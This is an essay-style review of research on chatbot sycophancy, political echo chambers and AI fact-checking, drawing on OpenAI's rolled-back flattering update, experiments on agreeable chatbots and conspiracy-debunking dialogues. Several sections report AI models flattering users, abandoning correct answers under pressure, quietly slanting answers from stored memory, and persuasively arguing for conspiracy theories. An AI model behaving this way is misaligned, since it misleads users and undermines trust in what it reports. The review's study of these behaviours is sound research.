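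The update had done well on the standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test that tracked sycophancy. It released the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it.

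ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the episode weakens the idea that a different source of income would be enough to prevent flattery. A company funded by subscriptions also wants to know which answers people like. But the episode supports Schneier and Sanders in another way, because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be useful, which is hard to measure, and gave more influence to clicks on a button, which are easy to count. Twitter's engineers did much the same with likes and replies.

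### Do people want to be flattered?

A thumbs-up takes a second and may be a poor measure of what people want from an assistant over time. Several research teams have run experiments on this and on how flattery affects its recipients.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest political results of these studies. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design of each. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with a version told to question them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

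*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the version that questioned them made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation. The ordinary GPT-4o did not make people significantly more extreme, which suggests that the danger lies in an assistant more flattering than the one OpenAI was then offering.

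In the other experiments, the researchers added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics, and tried newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also separated the effect of praising users from the effect of choosing facts that suited them. The one-sided facts made people more extreme, while the praise made the conversation enjoyable. Developers could therefore build a chatbot that is kind about a person's reasons for holding a view and still gives them the evidence on both sides. But participants preferred the flattering chatbots to those that challenged them. They also thought the flattering ones were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so developers who relied on users to report bias would probably penalize the wrong chatbots.

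Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 cases, other users had decided that the poster did behave badly, but eleven leading models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

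They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 percent higher. In a different experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

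Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market will not correct this, because the behavior that does the harm also attracts users. Their comparison can't quite show that, because it had no neutral version, partly since people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Most of us would rather hear that we behaved well than badly, but it doesn't follow that we would choose an assistant that flatters us over one that is friendly and sensible.

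### How sycophantic current models are

Two studies from late 2026 help fill that gap by comparing an ordinary assistant with more and less flattering versions, or with no assistant.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They compared it without special instructions to three versions with standing instructions, one to put accuracy ahead of agreement and two to flatter the user mildly or strongly. In three sets of questions with two possible answers, where a perfectly indifferent model would match the user's stated opinion half the time, the ordinary model matched it in 72 to 80 percent of cases. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question, the versions behaved very differently:

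| Version | Agreed with user's view, survey on language-technology research | Correct after pressure | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Strongly flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% | 53.6% |

The last column shows that all three versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed in whether they kept to correct answers when someone objected.

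Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. It had instructions to be polite but may still have sounded colder, so the researchers can't tell whether people disliked its disagreement or its tone. The two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary model.

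In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger experiment and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, about matters such as investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then consulted an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or no chatbot at all before deciding.

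The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse. This is probably because even slanted advice contains some useful information, and regular users have learned to discount the flattery. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, though it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

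People found this extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary version in their experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

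The four studies are consistent if people's approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to fairly agreeable, then levels off or falls. Rathje's and Cheng's teams compared flattery with opposition and found that people preferred flattery. Naveed and Fain found that people disliked a model less agreeable than today's, but neither they nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that people wanted a more agreeable one. If so, competition will keep assistants roughly as sycophantic as they are now. That is better than having them grow ever more sycophantic, but they are already sycophantic enough to drop a correct answer when a user complains.

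These were short encounters with unfamiliar chatbots, and users' tastes may change over months. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) raises the possibility that people keep using a flattering assistant partly because it makes talking to other people, who agree less readily, less satisfying. Political flattery may also grow as assistants remember more. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer them from the conversation.

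### Customers and courts

Hanania and Williams expect customers to keep chatbots honest, and Matthews suspects that the fear of lawsuits helps. They would predict both the lack of any rising trend across those 102 models and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its update once the flattery was obvious enough to embarrass the company.

Courts are also willing to punish technology companies for harm their products cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used their services, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health, Fortune reported. A chatbot company could reasonably expect similar cases if its product encouraged a delusion or a suicide. But these cases need an injured person who can show what caused the injury, and someone who became four points more certain about gun control after a pleasant chat has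 no such injury. Legal risk is therefore likely to make companies careful about the worst conversations without discouraging ordinary political flattery.

Business customers who check only the finished work will not always notice that an assistant is sycophantic either, let alone stop using it. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two e-mails and revised them with advice from one of the four versions. Their final e-mails were about equally good whichever version they had used. These were easy tasks, though, and flattery would surely do more harm in a contract or a diagnosis.

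The results in the table raise a more serious problem for the commercial argument, which applies to free users only if their assistant behaves like the one businesses pay for. Naveed and Fain changed only the instructions, and the strongly flattering version lost none of its general knowledge. A company could therefore use the same model to sell lawyers an assistant that keeps to its answers under pressure and give free users one that doesn't. Vox's warning that bias in one area damages a model elsewhere may hold for retraining a model to reflect its owner's politics, but it does not seem to apply to instructing one to be agreeable. More encouragingly, a company could also make its assistant much less sycophantic with a few paragraphs of instructions.

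### What would settle the matter

AI companies could answer most of the remaining questions themselves. OpenAI already tests new models on small groups of users and records their ratings and how much they use the product. It could give a random group an accuracy-first assistant for a year and compare how many of them cancelled, stopped using it or clicked on advertisements with the numbers for people who kept the ordinary one. It would need to separate the results for free users, subscribers and businesses. Researchers would also have to test both assistants on political questions with known answers, and vary politeness separately from agreement, which Naveed and Fain could not do.

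If the accurate assistant kept its paying customers but lost free users and advertising income, that would support Schneier and Sanders. If it lost users equally on every plan, that would suggest the cause was users' tastes. If it lost hardly anyone once people had got used to being contradicted, that would support Williams.

Outsiders can do less. They could put the same questions to ChatGPT and Claude every few months to see whether ChatGPT becomes more flattering as its advertising grows, but the companies behind them differ in many ways besides advertising. They could also compare countries with and without advertisements in ChatGPT to see whether the advertisements change particular answers, but this would miss any effect on training if people in both places were using the same model. To measure that effect, they would need OpenAI to publish how much weight it gave to users' approval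 before February 2026 and how much it gives now.

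## Do people avoid opposing views online and with AI?

In selective exposure, people choose for themselves what they like to read or hear, whereas an AI assistant can flatter people who never asked for flattery. Scholars worried about selective exposure before Google or Facebook existed, and some thought the internet could divide people just by making it easier to find what they liked.

### More to read, less in common

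Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, built a model around access, the number of people or sources someone can reach, and capacity, the number they have time for. The internet was multiplying access while capacity barely changed. By May 1996 the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and pages, and reading one month's new listings would have taken over five years. Once access exceeds capacity, people have to leave things out, and they choose what to leave out according to their tastes.

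Take a reader who has time for 20 items a day, in a world where one item in ten is congenial, meaning that it agrees with the reader's politics. If 100 items are available, only ten are congenial, so they can make up at most half of the day's reading. If 10,000 are available, 1,000 are congenial, and the reader can fill the whole day with them. The reader's tastes are the same in both cases. The largest possible congenial share is:

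(0.1 × items available) / 20

This reaches 100 percent at 200 items, after which a bigger web makes no difference to this reader. But someone whose views appear in one item in 10,000 would need 200,000 items. The model implies that the web helped people with unusual opinions or interests most. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mentioned militia groups, particle physicists and *Star Trek* fans who had found one another online.

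To measure how much two people have in common, they listed how much each knew about every topic and compared the lists. The same measure works for reading. If P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of items of each type that two people read, their similarity is:

S = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ × ‖P₂‖)

S is 1 if two readers read the same mix of items and 0 if they read nothing of the same type. Suppose there are ten equally common political viewpoints, the two readers prefer different ones, and each reads 20 items. If only 20 items are available, both read everything and S is 1. If 100 are available, each reads the ten items from their preferred viewpoint and ten more spread evenly over the other viewpoints, and S falls to about 0.29. With 200 or more, each can read only items from their preferred viewpoint, so S can be 0.

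Better search divides people whose tastes are narrower than the mix their surroundings expose them to, but it brings people together if they want more variety than their surroundings offer, as a conservative in a town with one liberal newspaper might. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not predict which would happen.

They also showed that more capacity doesn't help people who use it to read more of the same. An AI assistant that summarises ten articles in the time it takes to read one increases its user's capacity. In the model, the user's reading becomes more varied only if some of those articles come from the other side.

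### What people see and what they choose

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser added the fear that software would narrow what people saw by learning what they clicked on. When Karpf reviewed the research in 2019, he found so little evidence of either kind of isolation that he called the effect on the general public "negligible at best". Researchers with much better data have since found more separation than he did, but still not isolation.

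People often treat three claims as one: that they see few opposing views, that they avoid such views, and that seeing more would make them more moderate. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone who doesn't avoid opposing views may still see few in their feed because their friends happen to agree with them. Reading the other side every day may

lead a person to hate it instead of making them more moderate.

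Google Search offers a good test of avoidance, because researchers can compare the results people see with the ones they click. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. It saved their results pages, and the researchers also collected their clicks and wider browsing. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

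| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020 the news Google showed the two groups differed about as much as *The Washington Post* does from *The New York Times*, while the news they read across the web differed about as much as Fox News does from Breitbart. What people searched for, along with their age and other characteristics, explained most of the small difference in their results. So people on Google did favour their own side, mainly through their own choices. A small share of participants also did most of the very partisan or unreliable reading, with about 12 percent making 90 percent of visits to unreliable news sites.

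Facebook users were more separated. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that 208 million Americans could have seen in their feeds during the 2020 election with what they did see and what they engaged with. Liberals and conservatives were already fairly separate in the news they could have seen, and were more so in what they saw and still more in what they engaged with. The separation was also lopsided, since a substantial part of the news had an almost exclusively conservative audience.

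*Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's critique, questions whether Facebook's ranking caused the growth between the first two steps, as it appears to have. It notes that in Meta's trial of chronological feeds, people with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources than people with the chronological feed.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, looked at everything in people's feeds, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs. The median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from friends, pages and groups with similar politics and 14.7 percent from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw.

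Most of these studies may understate the separation because they score whole news sites, or the people who share them, rather than the content of each article. A Democrat and a Republican can both read *The New York Times* but choose columnists with opposite views. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained an LLM on articles that experts had rated from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to score about a million articles from 2019. About 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. The gap in slant between the average articles that Republicans and Democrats read through Facebook was 89 percent as large as the gap between *The New York Times* and Fox News. It was 53 percent larger than the gap found by scoring outlets.

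The articles that appeared in users' Facebook feeds accounted for 83 percent of the gap between what Democrats and Republicans read there, and users' clicks accounted for little of it. The researchers estimated that friends sharing articles they agreed with could explain much of the feeds' share. The gap was only slightly smaller when people went straight to a news site's home page, because Democrats and Republicans went to different sites.

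Many people therefore see little from the other side, but it is less clear that they avoid it. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Ro'ee Levy (2020) offered Facebook users free subscriptions to up to four news outlets, either liberal or conservative, chosen at random. About half of the people in each group accepted at least one. They then visited those outlets' websites more often, even when the outlets did not share their politics. Most of them had apparently been reading what was in front of them rather than avoiding the other side. Facebook, however, showed people fewer posts from the outlets they had subscribed to if those outlets opposed their views.

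Many people may be avoiding politics altogether. Karpf describes the political scientist Markus Prior's argument that, when television had only a few channels, people with no interest in politics still learned something about it from the evening news. Cable gave them other things to watch, and the knowledge gap between people who liked politics and people who didn't grew. Prior expected the internet to widen it further. But Karpf notes that researchers often found the opposite on social media, where political stories reached people who hadn't looked for them.

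### Does meeting the other side change minds?

The largest test of whether changing like-minded feeds makes people less extreme was one of Meta's 2020 trials, which Nyhan and colleagues ran on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down one group's feeds. These posts made up 36.2 percent of what that group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

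That result weakens the case for mixed feeds less than it first appears to. Posts from politically neutral sources replaced more of the like-minded posts than posts from the other side did, so the trial mostly tested a more neutral feed. Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. And the researchers could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, over four times the size of the effect that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later found.

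Two other experiments added opposing views instead of removing agreeable ones, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but the shift was not statistically significant.

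Levy found that two months after the offer, people offered opposing outlets felt slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered agreeable ones. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 among those who subscribed because of the offer. On the feeling thermometer, the offer narrowed the gap between their ratings of the two parties by 0.58 degrees, equivalent to one to three years of the gap's growth from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey data. Their opinions on political issues did not change.

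The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Bail's team found a change in policy positions, and Levy's clearest result was a change in feelings about parties.

The material was different too. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that Levy used news outlets. Bail's bots passed on messages from political elites, who are much more polarized than voters (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A news reader may learn why the other side is worried about something, whereas a senator's post often attacks the reader's own party. According to Science Trends' *Exposure To Opposing Political Opinions Online Can Increase Political Polarization*, Republicans might also have been reacting against elites as such.

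Another likely reason is that Levy's participants had more choice. Bail's participants took money to follow an account without knowing what it would post. Levy's participants could refuse the subscriptions, skip the posts or unsubscribe, and the larger of his two estimates applies only to people who accepted the subscriptions. Opposing views may do more good when people agree to hear them, though neither experiment isolated the effect of choice.

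Other evidence suggests the backlash Bail's team found is unusual. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* reports few such reactions even to very slanted news. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla studied Fox News viewers who watched an opposing channel for a sustained period. The viewers learned from it, and some of their attitudes became more moderate, but only on issues the channel covered.

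Sunstein's fear is justified only if people avoid opposing views and exposure to those views has a large effect, and the evidence for each is modest. A few posts from the other side in a long feed don't seem to do much. When Larooij and Törnberg promoted posts from political opponents in their simulated network, the artificial users still engaged mostly with their own side. Hours of detailed reporting may do more, and a chatbot could provide something closer to that. Whether it does depends on which assistant people choose, what they ask it, and what information it already has about them.

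### Choosing a chatbot for its politics

People will pick a partisan chatbot if offered one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could choose either a left-leaning or a right-leaning bot to check facts. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

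These figures are striking because politics ought to matter least when people choose a fact-checker. But the choice was artificial, since people have little else to go on when two bots differ only in their politics. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and its rivals can also consider price, speed and which one writes better code. Even so, more than a third of conservatives did not choose the bot on their own side.

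People who want a partisan assistant also have fairly few to choose from. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took broadly similar positions. GPT differed mainly in giving more balanced text, and Grok differed mainly in its positions on several questions about migration, crime and gender. The chatbots' answers tended to be closest to those of the largest party, the Social Democrats, though Grok's were equally close to those of the right-wing Moderates.

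*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how six assistants answered users with different politics. Grok stood out here too, because it adapted its answers to suit conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones. Grok 4.3 was more conservative than Grok 3 because it had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. If more companies' assistants favored one side like this, people could choose an assistant that matches their politics, as they do with news channels.

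A reputation for bias might speed this up. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes warnings that told Republicans that models like ChatGPT leaned left and told Democrats that the same models leaned right. A chatbot is less able to persuade people who think it is biased. That helps protect people from a slanted chatbot, but politicians could use the same warnings to turn their supporters against an accurate one. The partisan products that Hanania cited won few customers, but none was both free and one tap away, as rival chatbots often are.

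### Asking for the answer you want

People can get a one-sided answer even from a nonpartisan chatbot by asking it why the other side is wrong. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether people ask such questions more often with a chatbot than with a search engine.

Researchers asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt, or federal funding for cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a web search and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic, so any difference had to come from the tool or the way people used it. For each person, the researchers took the number of questions that favoured the person's existing view, subtracted the number that went against it, and divided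 the result by the total number of questions.

With web search the result was 1.5 percent, so people's searches were almost balanced. With the chatbot it was 15 percent, or 16 percent when the answers included links. Participants typed fuller sentences to the chatbot and included their opinions. One called American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking whether that was the real issue. Adding links did not make the questions more balanced, despite Benkler's hopes for them.

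The effect is smaller than it looks in percentages. People asked only three or four questions each, so 15 percent amounts to about half a question per person. Counting questions also understates how selective web search users were. They typed neutral searches, but then clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't.

The neutral chatbot did not change people's views any more than web search did, and the essays they wrote were equally one-sided in all three groups. The only sign of harm appeared when participants later read two new articles. Chatbot users favoured the article on their own side by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a scale of agreement, compared with 0.8 for web search users.

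In a second experiment, the researchers gave people a chatbot that shared their opinion, one that opposed it, or a neutral one. The net share of confirming questions rose to 43 percent with the agreeable chatbot. This may be partly because it offered people arguments for their side and they accepted, as one participant did by writing, "Yeah, give me that information please." Users of the agreeable chatbot moved slightly further towards the view they already held, by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, though the difference from the neutral version fell just short of statistical significance. They did not see the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

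The chatbot that opposed people's views did not make their questions more balanced, but it made their essays less one-sided. They kept asking for support, but the chatbot gave them counter-arguments, and some of those ended up in their essays. This is encouraging for anyone designing an assistant, because a slanted question need not lead to a slanted result. But the result depends on the assistant's answer, and today's assistants tend to favour their users' views.

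### What the assistant remembers

An assistant that stores information about its users could slant its answers even when their questions are neutral. Such slanting would be closer to Pariser's filter bubble than to selective exposure, because the user might not want or notice it.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republicans or Democrats through its memory and its custom instructions (standing notes users write about themselves). They then asked it eight questions about other subjects, and it adapted its answers to the politics it had inferred. When it had no information about a user, its answers were most like those it gave to users on the left, so a conservative who turned off the memory would not necessarily get a neutral assistant.

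*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok did something similar on gun control for users who had not revealed a view on it. Other companies made different choices. Claude declined to discuss politics with most users, and it engaged more with conservatives but did not change its position to suit them. The six assistants mostly kept to the same positions on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, though Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Adapting to a user's politics is therefore a design decision that a company can reverse, but a company can also introduce it without telling anyone.

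Both audits used invented users with clear political identities. A real person's history with an assistant might be mostly recipes and spreadsheets, with little about politics. The audits show that memory can slant answers, but not how often it does or whether this changes anyone's opinions.

### The people who never ask

All three risks apply only to people who bring politics to a chatbot. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that most people will still read little political news, and Prior's account of cable television is a reason to take that prediction seriously. On Facebook, people with no interest in politics still come across some, and Levy's participants read opposing news because it turned up in their feeds, whereas a chatbot usually responds only when someone asks it a question.

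About 54 percent of American adults regularly got news through social media in 2025, according to a survey that Braghieri and colleagues cite. If much of that audience moved to AI assistants, people who like politics could learn much more about it while everyone else came across it less. Many people would then stop reading opposing views without having tried to avoid them.

Among people who do ask, the evidence is strongest for slanted questions, because Sharma and colleagues assigned people to different tools and recorded what they typed. But the effect was small and did little harm when the assistant gave a balanced answer. A chatbot's memory of its users is probably the greater danger, because it can affect even people who aren't looking for their own side, and most of them couldn't compare their answers with a neighbour's. So far, though, researchers have shown only that memory changes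 answers. Choosing a chatbot for its politics will matter more if companies begin to compete on politics, which few do now.

Robertson's method would work for chatbots. Volunteers could let researchers record their searches and their conversations with an assistant, which would show how often they asked about politics and how they phrased their questions. With a company's help, researchers could switch memory off for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and compare the political answers the two groups received. They would need to score the content of each answer, since Braghieri's team showed how much an average for a whole source can hide. They would also need to measure the volunteers' beliefs before and after the experiment.

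To study partisan choice, researchers could adapt Levy's experiment by giving people free subscriptions to assistants with different political leanings. Levy found that people read outlets they disagreed with once those outlets were easy to reach. If people kept using an assistant that disagreed with them even when an agreeable one was just as easy to open, that would be good evidence that they avoid opposing views less than Sunstein feared.

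## Do chatbots move people towards accurate, shared beliefs?

Matthews and Williams hope that chatbots will bring people's beliefs closer together and closer to the facts. For that to happen, the leading models have to give similar answers, the answers have to be right, and people have to believe them. People also have to ask chatbots about politics without being paid to. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, though rarely in the same study.

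### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask "is this true?" Grok usually answers within seconds. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English, made from February to September 2025 to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own bot on X. When both bots rated the same post, their ratings agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

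*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 percent of the time. On a later set of 188 posts, Grok matched a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. Grok therefore agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but they often disagreed about these posts.

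Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found more agreement between the bots. Perplexity, given a sample of the same posts, agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. These figures leave out the posts that Grok rated partly true, about a fifth of those it answered. Perplexity reached a verdict on 167 of these in the sample and rated 100 accurate. Particle News reported a similar pattern in a test by Lenz Research, which put 1,000 claims to five AI systems. All five gave the same verdict on only about a third of the claims, and that verdict was almost never between true and false. The models seem to agree much more on clear cases than on half-truths, which are common in political argument.

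Chatbots also do badly with fresh news. In January 2026 NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described Grok's trouble with an earlier flood of fake and recycled footage. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that when Grok answered correctly about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, it sometimes cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims and reports that they also depended on fact-checkers' work. Chatbots still need reporters and fact-checkers, whose work they can spread very cheaply but whom they can't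 easily replace.

Unlike most systems for correcting falsehoods, chatbots have the advantage of being able to tell people that a claim is true. Grok judged 51.4 percent of the posts that users questioned to be true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. Community Notes cannot display a note confirming a post, and professional fact-checkers rarely publish favourable verdicts. If Grok was roughly right, about half of these doubts were misplaced, and almost nothing else on X would have told users so. But only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which falls well short of the "see for yourself" culture that Benkler admired.

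### Two political centres

Burn-Murdoch looked at political opinions instead of factual claims. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated politics and half had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs, according to Hvylya. He matched personas to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

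Chatbots pushed users away from the extremes even when they had information about the user's politics, but Grok pushed towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed towards the centre-left.

No real people took part in these conversations, so the analysis shows which way the chatbots lean, but not whether they would change anyone's views. A lifelong socialist might find a centrist chatbot irritating and stop using it. The two directions in which the chatbots lean also matter if Republicans and Democrats choose different ones. Renault and colleagues found that the people who asked Grok to check posts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. If each party ends up with its own chatbot, extreme views could become less common while a smaller gap between the parties remains.

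Renault's team also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers revealed which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the optimism about chatbots changing minds goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each of the 2,190 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An LLM condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to the participant's evidence, and the participant rated the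 statement again. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

The same three researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Just the Facts* (2026). Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23 percent ended up leaning against it, while most of the rest still believed it but less firmly.

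They also removed parts of the conversation one at a time to see why it worked. When they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. Announcing beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds made no detectable difference, nor did calling the exchange a debate or halving the length of the replies. Differences smaller than about six points could have gone undetected in these comparisons. A single tailored message kept roughly 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

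Williams suggested that people accept correction from a chatbot because it is patient and doesn't threaten their status. Those qualities may help, but most of the effect seems to come from the facts the chatbot presents. A well-prepared person might therefore do as well, although nobody can prepare for every theory a stranger might bring up. In a separate study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI.

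Beliefs about election fraud are a harder test, because giving them up can mean siding with the other party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 US presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. For some, the AI fact-checked their particular claim in conversation, and for others it also appealed to their values. Both approaches reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between the two. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though they also had the most confidence to lose.

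Not every attempt has worked. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, most people kept their original views. The chatbot sometimes didn't follow its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may explain part of the difference from more successful attempts. But the average change can also be large when many people barely change their views, because a minority change theirs a lot.

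In most of these experiments, people signed up for an online study and talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instructions. Its effects look more modest in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), in which British participants researching political topics learned as much with a chatbot as with a web search, but no more. The best evidence that an ordinary chatbot brings people's views closer together is still Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which even a somewhat flattering chatbot narrowed disagreements.

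### Arguing for falsehoods

If facts persuade people, false statements presented as facts may too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. People who heard the case for the conspiracy thought the arguments were stronger, and said they had learned more, than people who heard the case against it. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and nearly as effectively.

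The chatbot had some advantages when it argued for the truth. When it argued against a theory, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods also left people believing the theory less than they had before the first.

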